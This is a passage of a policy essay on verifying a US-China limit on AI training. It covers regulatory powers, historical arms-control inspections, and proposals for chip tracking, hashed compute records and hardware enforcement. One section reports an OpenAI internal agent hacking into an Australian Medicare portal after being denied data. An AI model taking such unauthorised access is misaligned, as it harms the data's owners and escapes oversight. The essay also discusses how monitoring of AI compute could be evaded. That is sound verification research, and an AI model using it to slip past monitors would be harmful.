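An AI limit would be easier to enforce in one respect, because far fewer companies can train a frontier model than can make foam, but violations would be harder to detect. CFC-11 escapes into air that crosses borders, so China's neighbours could confirm from their own stations that emissions had fallen. A training run releases no such trace. It also took more than five years from the start of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to the first paper reporting it. That delay did little lasting harm because the ozone layer recovers over decades, but detecting a violation of an AI limit five years late would be useless to a country with a seven-month lead.

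### What Beijing can order

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer its public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this filing system as the main clearance mechanism for such services. Officials can also require companies to explain their training data and algorithms.

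These rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A laboratory could train a very large model for its own use without filing it, so Beijing would need a new rule to enforce a cap on training compute.

The Chinese government could easily put pressure on a large company. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered Chinese app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi within days of its listing in New York, and it later fined Didi about 8 billion yuan. A state-backed investor holds 1 per cent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which gives the investor a seat on that subsidiary's board.

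China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work and keep what they learn about it secret. An intelligence agency could use the law either to obtain an AI laboratory's records and expose a forbidden training run, or to enlist the laboratory in one.

No single Chinese agency holds all these powers. The industry ministry handles technical standards, the planning commission handles computing infrastructure, and the police and the Ministry of State Security handle security enforcement. Asia Society finds that none of them combines authority over these areas with specialised knowledge of the most advanced models. Unlike an American testing centre, China's AI safety association is a network of institutions that does not evaluate models itself, although several of its members do.

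This division affects how far other states can rely on a Chinese promise. The commerce and foreign ministries can take part in talks, but Asia Society notes that they have no authority over the military, the security services or economic planning. The armed forces have their own teams that look for useful breakthroughs in commercial technology. If the foreign ministry gave American negotiators an assurance, its diplomats might not know whether it covered a company working for the army. Xi could give orders to all of these bodies, so his personal commitment would be more reliable than a ministry's, provided that someone checked whether they obeyed.

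### What Washington can order

The US government has strong powers over who may use a model but weak powers over who may train it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic's newest models, as Dodge and Hochberg described. The department could not issue a comparable order to a company that wanted to train a larger model in Texas and keep it there.

The US government once had a small part of the necessary oversight of AI companies. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could restore the rule just as quickly, but a rival state would have little reason to rely on it unless Congress made it law.

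Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release, so that agencies can run classified tests of its ability to attack computer systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing such models, but it cannot block a release. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a version of it in both countries.

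Other officials can compel disclosure after something has gone wrong. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expects the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to demand testimony and documents in its investigation of several AI companies. The investigation could uncover a breach of an AI limit, though the FTC is looking into possible deception and risks to consumers.

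State governments require more disclosure than the federal government does. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 will require incident reports within 72 hours. These reports go to state officials, who have no role in negotiating with China, and neither law caps training. The White House has proposed a federal law that would override state AI laws. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal as not yet enacted.

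The Constitution would limit inspections even if Congress wanted them. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a workplace safety inspector could not enter a plumbing and electrical firm without consent or a warrant. The court makes exceptions for heavily regulated trades, of which it counted only four in 2015: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. A treaty can't remove this protection, because treaties are subject to the Constitution.

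Congress has already had to fit foreign inspections into US law. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required a warrant for any inspection that a site's owner refused. For routine visits to declared plants, officials can get an administrative warrant, which requires no evidence of wrongdoing. For a visit prompted by an accusation, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

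An AI treaty would probably face the same problem with secret sites, where inspections would matter most. Administrative warrants could cover routine inspections of declared data centres, but an American judge might not accept a Chinese tip about a secret site as grounds for a search, especially if Beijing wouldn't reveal its source. Congress could make inspections easier by requiring companies to agree to them as a condition of a licence or government contract. Chinese officials might still see a court's refusal as an excuse to block an inspection, whatever the judge's reasons.

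Washington also keeps some of its oversight secret. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration was not publishing its rules for the most advanced models. A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to release them so that Congress could use them in writing legislation. One reason for some of the secrecy is that the thresholds in the cyber tests could reveal what American hackers can do. But if members of Congress lack full access to the rules, Chinese officials can hardly judge whether American companies are following them.

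### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should then assess the system. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

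Trump's AI safety accord, which he called "morally binding", does not cap training or create any legal duty. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks notes that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. He compares the accord with the agreements his team used to negotiate, which by law had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

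The US AI accord might help Washington learn what its companies are doing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names neither a government-appointed auditor nor a standard testing method, so one company's clean report may mean much less than another's. The reports go to the company's own board, so a foreign government would see them only if the company or Washington chose to share them.

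According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced in December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. If a company let its auditor examine training records, it would at least create evidence usable under a later treaty, and its consent would avoid the need for a warrant.

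### A break-in that nobody noticed

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal AI agent at OpenAI was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health body, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

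Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare break-in at the time. In July, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI began reviewing their past activity. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and that OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August.

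On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency's inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and ordered an investigation into why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

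The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the incident, then at least 29 more to tell Australia. A legal duty to report within 72 hours could have removed most of the second delay, but only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened the first. California's reporting rule might not have applied, because it mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe.

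A government can't reliably certify that its AI companies are obeying a limit if the companies themselves may have missed a breach. If the US government had certified at the end of June that no American AI system had broken into a foreign government's computers, the statement would have been sincere but false. The same problem would arise under any limit on what AI systems may do, such as a cap on how much research they carry out without human direction, because a company might have to search billions of records to find a breach. The problem is smaller for a cap on training compute because a company is unlikely to overlook a run that occupies thousands of its chips for weeks, although it could still hide the run from its government.

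### Who answers for a company's violation

A private company's conduct does not automatically count as its government's under international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible for what a company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Unless an AI treaty added to these rules, a government could quietly encourage a company to break the limit, and its rival would have to prove that the government had given an order.

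The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids the state to do, and to pass criminal laws to enforce this. A government that makes a serious effort meets this obligation even if a company secretly breaks the law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter. It makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a company's forbidden training run would be the state's violation even if the government didn't know about it, so the government would have a strong reason to find out.

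The strict rule could also discourage governments from reporting violations. Suppose a government discovers that one of its companies has broken the limit, and the penalty is 30 if the other side finds out. If the government thinks the chance of that is 25 per cent, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is 7.5, and it will report the violation only if the penalty for doing so is lower. Negotiators could set a penalty of 5 for a government that reports promptly. They would need to make the lower penalty conditional on destroying the forbidden model. Otherwise, a state could build one in secret, blame a company, accept the penalty of 5 and keep the model.

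When a government blames a company for breaking the limits, a rival may not believe it, because a guilty government would do the same as an innocent one. Suppose inspectors find a forbidden run, and the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the government ordered it. If the government blames the company, the rival's estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Opening the site and handing over the company's chip records would be stronger evidence of innocence. If the rival thinks an innocent government would be 80 per cent likely to do this and a guilty one 20 per cent, its estimate should fall to 20 per cent once the government does it.

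Each government would have trouble convincing the other that a company had broken the limits without state direction. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme behind civilian cover, which gives American officials a precedent for distrusting the distinction between company and state. Beijing can also remove an app from every phone store in the country, which makes it harder to believe that a leading laboratory had defied it, though the CFC-11 factories suggest that Chinese companies can break a ban without orders from the top. Washington could point to its courts and the limits on its powers, but Asia Society warns that Washington's close cooperation with the leading laboratories reinforces a belief in Beijing that these companies are becoming part of the American national-security state. Classified testing helps Washington learn what its companies have built, but it also gives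 Chinese officials another reason to hold that belief.

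## Inspections that reveal less

A better inspection design can sometimes make an agreement possible when argument can't. In the earlier example of two states that disagreed about how decisive AI would be, the first needed an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation. The second expected to gain 5 from the agreement but refused to join because it would lose 6 from inspections that good. If a new design gave the first state the same 80 per cent chance but reduced the second's loss to 4, both could sign without changing their minds about AI or each other.

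### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. International inspectors give the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive. They monitor vehicles leaving the site while they negotiate with the state over what they may see, and the state must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

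The convention calls these negotiated limits managed access. The hosts may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can ask the inspectors to pick some of the buildings at random instead of entering them all. They can also restrict chemical analysis to whether particular chemicals are present, with the inspectors' instruments set to report only matches with a list of relevant substances. A factory can therefore show that a sample contains no nerve agent without revealing what else is in it. Hosts who withhold full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way.

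The United States had proposed inspections with far fewer restrictions in 1984, but by 1991 it wanted limits to protect its own secrets, much as it had with intermediate-range missiles. Meanwhile, British officials had practised challenge inspections at their own military sites and concluded that some access was possible even at very sensitive ones.

No state has requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would have to make a serious charge, might have to expose the intelligence behind it, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The accused could use the four and a half days to remove evidence, or retaliate with an accusation of its own. Members have preferred quiet consultations, and in Syria inspectors investigated chemical attacks under other arrangements. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but there is little evidence either way because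 none has taken place.

The timetable would not work for AI, because a developer could delete a forbidden model in minutes, while chemical weapons can leave traces for weeks or longer. Inspectors would need records made before anyone became suspicious.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried out inspection methods before they had agreed to rely on them. To check the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, the Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions from close by, while Soviet officials preferred distant seismographs, which required fewer visitors. In the Joint Verification Experiment, a Soviet team helped measure an American explosion in Nevada in August, and an American team did the same at a Soviet explosion near Semipalatinsk in September.

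In the American method, engineers lowered a cable into a hole near the one containing the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable. Electrical pulses sent down the cable bounced back from the crushed end, so instruments could measure how fast the shock wave advanced. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave. Both sides also recorded the seismic waves.

The experiment showed that each side's scientists could work at the other's test site, and the two methods gave similar results for the Soviet explosion. This supported the seismologists who thought that Washington had been overestimating the size of Soviet tests. But it couldn't prove that every earlier test had stayed within the limit, because nobody had taken cable measurements of those tests. It also didn't measure the chance of finding a secret test, since both governments had announced these two in advance.

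A cable so close to a bomb might also pick up electrical signals that revealed something about its design. The verification protocol of 1990 therefore provided for "anti-intrusiveness" devices to block such signals. The protocol let each side use the cable method on any of the other's tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons.

### Counting chips

The main AI proposals also try to answer a narrow question while hiding everything else. The table compares three of them.

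| Proposal | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | What both sides must trust | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips there are, and where | What the chips compute | The starting count and each chip's identity | In commercial use, but not under a treaty |
| Checked records of chip use | Whether sampled work was as declared and within the rules | Models, data and code | The recording devices, the sites' physical security and a shared checking facility | Small tests and pilots |
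| Hardware that enforces rules | That chips will refuse forbidden work | Most permitted work | A processor, its enclosure and the process for changing the rules | Design stage |

Chip inventories have advanced furthest, because companies and export-control officials already want them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 chips and helps establish where they are operating, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install the tool, and plans to check shipments in person. A bill in Congress would require location tracking for exported chips. A House committee passed it in 2026, and senators put a version into their annual defence bill, as Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports.

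Beijing would have good reason to reject a count run by an American company that works with American security agencies. In *Part III* of a study of AI chip controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) instead propose an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. New chips would be fairly easy to register at the factory. Chips already in use would be harder to account for, and a state could claim that some had gone missing. A registry would also expose the location of military computers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest researching data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before an army moved them somewhere secret.

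### Checking records without reading them

An inventory can't distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work. To do that, Harack and his co-authors propose a system with five steps:

1. While a data centre works, trusted hardware computes a "hash" of the data it handles. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the contents. The inspecting state receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
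2. The inspecting state later selects some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them.
3. The operator sends the data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
4. Software that both sides accept confirms that the data match the hashes and checks the work against the agreed rules.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

The inspecting state can keep its tests secret too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw it in advance could train a model to pass it.

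Inspectors need to check relatively few records to detect falsification. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if an operator has falsified one record in every thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total. The calculation assumes that the operator must produce a record of everything, which is the hardest condition to guarantee.

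"Confidential computing", a security feature of recent AI chips, can produce the records. It keeps data private while proving which program ran. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this probably good enough for commercial models. But manufacturers didn't design it to resist a great power, and he thinks it might be foolhardy to assume that the United States or China couldn't break it.

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, without relying on any processor that both governments would have to trust. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, would give the operator a copy of every hash sent to the inspectors, so the operator could confirm that nothing else was leaving. The devices would also remove places in the network traffic where the operator might hide messages. The researchers estimate that a small team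 could build a demonstration in a few months. Even if the devices worked, they would only make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building. They wouldn't directly stop the work, and they wouldn't help with a data centre the inspectors didn't know about.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are also optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They recommend combining six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices on network cables, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that states could get round the first three layers, which are technical, until research has progressed substantially. The other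 three need less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear.

Suppose each layer had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, independently of the rest. Together the six would have a 95 per cent chance. But if a hidden site defeated all three technical layers, the chance would fall to 78 per cent. Extra layers are worth most when no single trick can defeat several of them.

### Tests on real hardware

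Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. He thinks the approach could work at scale today. But the participants were cooperating, so the demonstration is weak evidence about what would happen if one of them had a spy agency's resources and wanted to cheat.

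Kimpson (2026) ran a more adversarial test in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a sensor on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip to record 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the electrical current patterns of permitted work, without any examples of training runs. It then monitored the chip continuously while bursts of training interrupted the permitted work. It detected all 188 bursts, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

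The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson allowed a little training into that recording, the monitor could miss hidden training. Deliberately running some training to test the monitor exposed this failure only in some cases. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the original recording closely.

The experiment also used one chip and a very small model. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving suspiciously together, but Kimpson didn't test this.

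Larger trials are under way. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that repeats samples of a data centre's work on a rack of H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both its successes and its failures. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* rates several essential parts of the technology, including the physical security of sites, as "not on track" and says that hostile testing of the repeat-the-work method has not begun. Lucid was seeking to advance this work, so it had an interest in stressing the gaps, but also in making the technology look promising.

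### Chips that enforce the rules

The third proposal would need the fewest inspections. Aarne and Petrie describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a second processor sits beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. This processor could report what the chip had done or block forbidden work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it could also account for all of the chip's computing, and so prove that the chip had not performed certain operations.

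Both governments would have to believe that the second processor contained no hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply one, with the device shutting down if the two disagreed. Inspectors could also test finished devices at random. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors who examined one device in every thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one altered device. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about adding new features to AI chips themselves, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They also expect that replacing enough of the old chips would take years.

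It might seem that chips which enforce the rules would make an agreement more stable than chips which only report violations. Aarne and Petrie argue that the opposite is usually true. Their model gives the agreement a value of 1 to each state, and gives both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *r* the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to cheat would win. Each state does better by keeping the agreement if

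*V*(1 − *r*)*w* < 1

With a *V* of 1.5 and an *r* of 10 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only if *w* is above 74 per cent. If the chips only report what they do, a state that detects cheating can return to full speed at once, so *w* should stay fairly close to 50 per cent. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to disable the restrictions could get ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. That might raise *w* to 80 per cent, which would make cheating worthwhile.

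If breaking the rules for a few hours could give a state lasting dominance, detection would come too late and only enforcement would help. A reporting system also leaves every state with unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could follow if the agreement failed.

The result is sensitive to how much a state wants to win. If *V* is 2 instead of 1.5, cheating pays once *w* is above 56 per cent, and even fast detection might not keep *w* below that. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would be more tempted to cheat than the model implies if it would much rather lose the race than suffer a catastrophe.

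### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

The political scientist Jane Vaynman has argued that improving monitoring also improves spying. A drone or satellite that can detect a forbidden weapon can usually detect other things, so the inspected state may fear the technology more as it improves. The inspected state has to be able to see what the inspectors collect, rather than rely on a promise to ignore the extra information.

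Daley turns this into a design requirement he calls filterability. The equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what was collected, kept and disclosed. The chemical inspectors' restricted instruments and the devices on the nuclear test cables are early examples. For AI, Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that a whole system could do this against a hostile state.

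Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a secret if the inspector may keep asking questions. An inspector could ask whether a training run was larger than a chosen size, picking each size to halve the remaining range. Ten such questions would narrow the run's size to about a thousandth of the original range. Negotiators would therefore have to limit which questions inspectors may ask and how many, as well as how detailed the answers are.

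Daley argues more broadly that progress on one problem can worsen another. When a state hands over less data for fear of spying, opponents of the agreement in the other country use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more access, which increases the fear of spying.

This can happen even if the technology keeps improving. In the example at the start of this discussion, the second state accepted inspections that caused it a loss of 4. Suppose new software raises the first state's chance of detecting cheating from 80 to 90 per cent, but also lets that state infer enough secrets from the same records to raise the loss to 6. The second state would then refuse. It might agree to hand over fewer records, and the deal would survive if the software could still detect cheating 80 per cent of the time with those. But the deal would fail if the first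 state's legislators had heard about the 90 per cent and now insisted on it.

The cycle isn't inevitable, since better satellites helped make the missile agreements of the 1970s possible. Daley suggests slowing it by having technical experts from both sides test what the equipment detects and leaks before governments commit to a position. An international group of seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, though it took two decades.

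For AI, the Chinese half of such a group barely exists. Cankaya described the Chinese community working on AI treaty verification as "essentially nonexistent" in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, written after a workshop of about 40 specialists in Berkeley. Dong has called for Chinese and American scientists to work out how independent checks could protect model weights and trade secrets, so there is at least some interest in Beijing. Without Chinese engineers to help design the equipment and try to break it, Chinese officials would have to rely on an American assurance that it reveals only what it should.

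## Reciprocity, phasing and side payments

Better inspection equipment can't save an agreement if one government finds the terms unfair, distrusts the other too much to begin, or expects to lose more from inspections than it would gain. Negotiators can respond by applying the same rules to both sides, starting with a smaller agreement, or adding a side payment, which is a benefit from outside the agreement.

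### The American offer of 1967

During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons complained that inspectors would visit their civilian nuclear plants but not those of the nuclear powers. According to an account published by the IAEA, they shared West Germany's fear of industrial espionage. A West German reactor builder might lose its designs to inspectors while its American competitor's designs stayed secret.

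On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities, public and private, except those with "direct national security significance". Carter (1978), in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*, explained that Johnson had wanted to show that inspections would put no country at a commercial disadvantage. Suppose inspections cost a country 6, half of it because its competitors are exempt. Inspecting the competitors too would cut its cost (*C*) to 3, even though inspectors saw just as much of its own plants.

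West Germany and Japan ratified the treaty in 1975 and 1976, but both had obtained other concessions too, so it is hard to say how much the offer contributed. The offer changed little in practice. The American agreement with the IAEA took effect only in 1980, and according to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), the agency has made very little use of such offers from any of the five recognised nuclear powers. Checking that a power station isn't supplying a secret bomb programme has little point in a country that openly builds bombs. It would also have taken a lot of inspectors' time. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that covering all the nuclear material in eight nuclear-armed states would take 35,000 days a year, when the IAEA needed 8,200 for its existing inspections.

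Reciprocal inspections under an AI limit would settle a complaint about fairness and also let the United States and China check each other's data centres, which both would want to do. But Johnson's exemption for military sites would not work. He could leave them out because nobody needed to find out whether the United States had nuclear weapons. Under an AI limit, a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden training run in its military and intelligence data centres.

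### When equal rules have unequal costs

Negotiators who want equal inspections can equalise the number of visits or the share of sites visited. Suppose one country has 200 large data centres and the other has 40. If each may visit 20 sites a year, inspectors cover 10 per cent of the sites in the first country and half of those in the second. If each may visit half of the other's sites, the first country must accept 100 visits and the second only 20. The Open Skies Treaty handled a similar problem by roughly matching flights to territory. The United States had to accept up to 42 observation flights a year, and Portugal two.

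Identical limits can also require one side to give up more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft AI treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have been illegal. The United States and China would face the same thresholds, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. Its laboratories could no longer use their much greater compute to train larger models.

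The draft gives other countries less standing than the United States and China, which would be the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement. The council could later admit others, but a country that joined under rules written by these two would have much the same complaint as the non-nuclear states had in the 1960s.

Some Americans prefer openly unequal terms. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations fellow, as wanting agreements with "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Beijing would probably resist anything that looked like second-class status. In The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), the arms control specialist Tong Zhao says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of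 agreements with a technologically superior country, a wariness the article links to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century. Americans, for their part, fear that the terms will favour China. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and obtains easier terms, and reports that Washington now thinks China's entry into the World Trade Organization put American companies at a disadvantage.

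MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem by not bargaining. They adopt a suggestion from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that the two countries act in "parallel", each sharing its methods for testing models and taking whatever precautions it thinks wise, whether or not the other does the same. A government that would have taken a precaution anyway loses nothing extra if its rival doesn't, so *L* is zero and it needs no verification. But parallel action covers only what each government would do alone, and neither has shown any wish to stop a valuable training run by itself.

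### Starting with a smaller agreement

Under the formula, a small agreement is not automatically easier to accept than a large one, even though a cautious government might want to try it first. The suspicious government in the earlier examples put the chance of cheating (*q*) at 0.8, its net gain (*B* − *C*) at 8 and the loss from a missed violation (*L*) at 100, so it could tolerate a 10 per cent chance of missing a violation and needed a 90 per cent chance of detection. A trial one-tenth the size would reduce the net gain to 0.8 and the loss to 10, so the tolerance would be 0.8/(0.8 × 10), which is still 10 per cent.

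Phasing helps if good conduct in the trial lowers suspicion. If *q* fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the government's tolerance for the full agreement would rise to 8/40, or 20 per cent, so the government would need only an 80 per cent chance of detection.

That fall in *q* requires strong evidence. The odds that the rival will cheat must drop from 4:1 to 2:3, so its good conduct must be six times as likely from an honest state as from a cheater. In the earlier example of gaps in data-centre records, a clean year was only a third more likely from an honest state. At that rate, the government would need more than six clean years.

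Phasing can also deter cheating, because a rival caught in the first stage loses the benefits of later stages. Suppose cheating in the trial is worth 1 to the rival, and being caught would lose it 9 in future benefits. A 10 per cent chance of detection is then enough to deter it. But the stronger this incentive is, the less a state can learn from a clean trial, since even a rival that plans to cheat later has reason to comply now. The incentive is missing in the final stage, when the rival has no later benefits to lose.

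American and Soviet arms control became more intrusive in steps. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the change from the satellite-monitored missile limits of 1972 to START I in 1991, which had a 74-page inspection protocol. This only weakly supports phasing, because Soviet violations in the meantime gave Washington more reason for suspicion, and Gorbachev's arrival probably did more to make inspections possible than the record of the earlier treaties.

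### The Iran agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, was phased from the start. Under an interim deal of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent, which is much closer to bomb-grade than the level power stations need. In return, it received limited sanctions relief, including 4.2 billion dollars of its own frozen money in instalments. Both sides largely kept their promises while they negotiated the full agreement.

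In the next stage, Iran had to act first. By January 2016 it had shipped out about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. Once the IAEA had confirmed this, the United States and the European Union lifted or suspended most of their nuclear sanctions. The American president waived the main sanctions laws, and was not due to ask Congress to repeal them until 2023.

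Inspectors had regular access to Iran's declared nuclear sites. If they suspected an undeclared one, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle the matter. A commission then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more to comply. Five of the commission's eight members could order access, so the United States, the European Union and the three European powers could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to remove small equipment, but supporters replied that traces of uranium would remain.

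The limits on centrifuges were to start lapsing after ten years and those on enrichment after 15, although some monitoring would last for 20 or 25. Many opponents therefore expected Iran to comply, collect the benefits and wait. If they were right, clean reports gave them no reason to lower their estimate of *q*.

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. He objected to the agreement's expiry dates and its failure to cover missiles, and complying for longer would not have resolved either objection. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. That September, Britain, France and Germany used the agreement's procedure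 to restore UN sanctions.

Iran and the United States had therefore managed to exchange restrictions for benefits in stages, despite being adversaries. But by 2018 the decision whether to continue belonged to Trump, who had opposed the agreement before it took effect, so the case is a poor test of whether good conduct persuades people who are undecided. The staging also left Iran exposed, because it had given up uranium and equipment that would take time to replace, while Trump could restore American sanctions with a signature. China could reasonably cite Iran's experience as a reason to refuse an AI agreement that required it to open its data centres in the first year in return for benefits that an American president could cancel.

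### Stages for an AI limit

Scher and colleagues include a plan for reaching their full treaty in stages. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin much more modestly, with regular meetings of technical experts, and consider red lines or release restrictions only after the meetings had built some trust. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* describes an option in between, in which the two countries would agree on how to test models but each keep its own results private. They could share the results later, probably with inspections or reports on data-centre activity to an international body.

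Meetings and common tests would require little sacrifice, so they would reveal less about a country's intent than stopping a valuable training run would. If one country offered to stop a run, the other's response would be informative even if it refused to do the same.

AI may also advance faster than trust can grow. Suppose good conduct reduces *q* from 0.8 to 0.4, but more powerful AI has meanwhile doubled *L* to 200. The tolerance is then 8/(0.4 × 200), or 10 per cent, the same as before the trial. Scher and colleagues warn that delay could also make verification harder, as chips spread and the supply chain becomes less concentrated. Early stages would therefore have to last months rather than years and include a concession that a dishonest state would find hard to make.

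### Paying for consent

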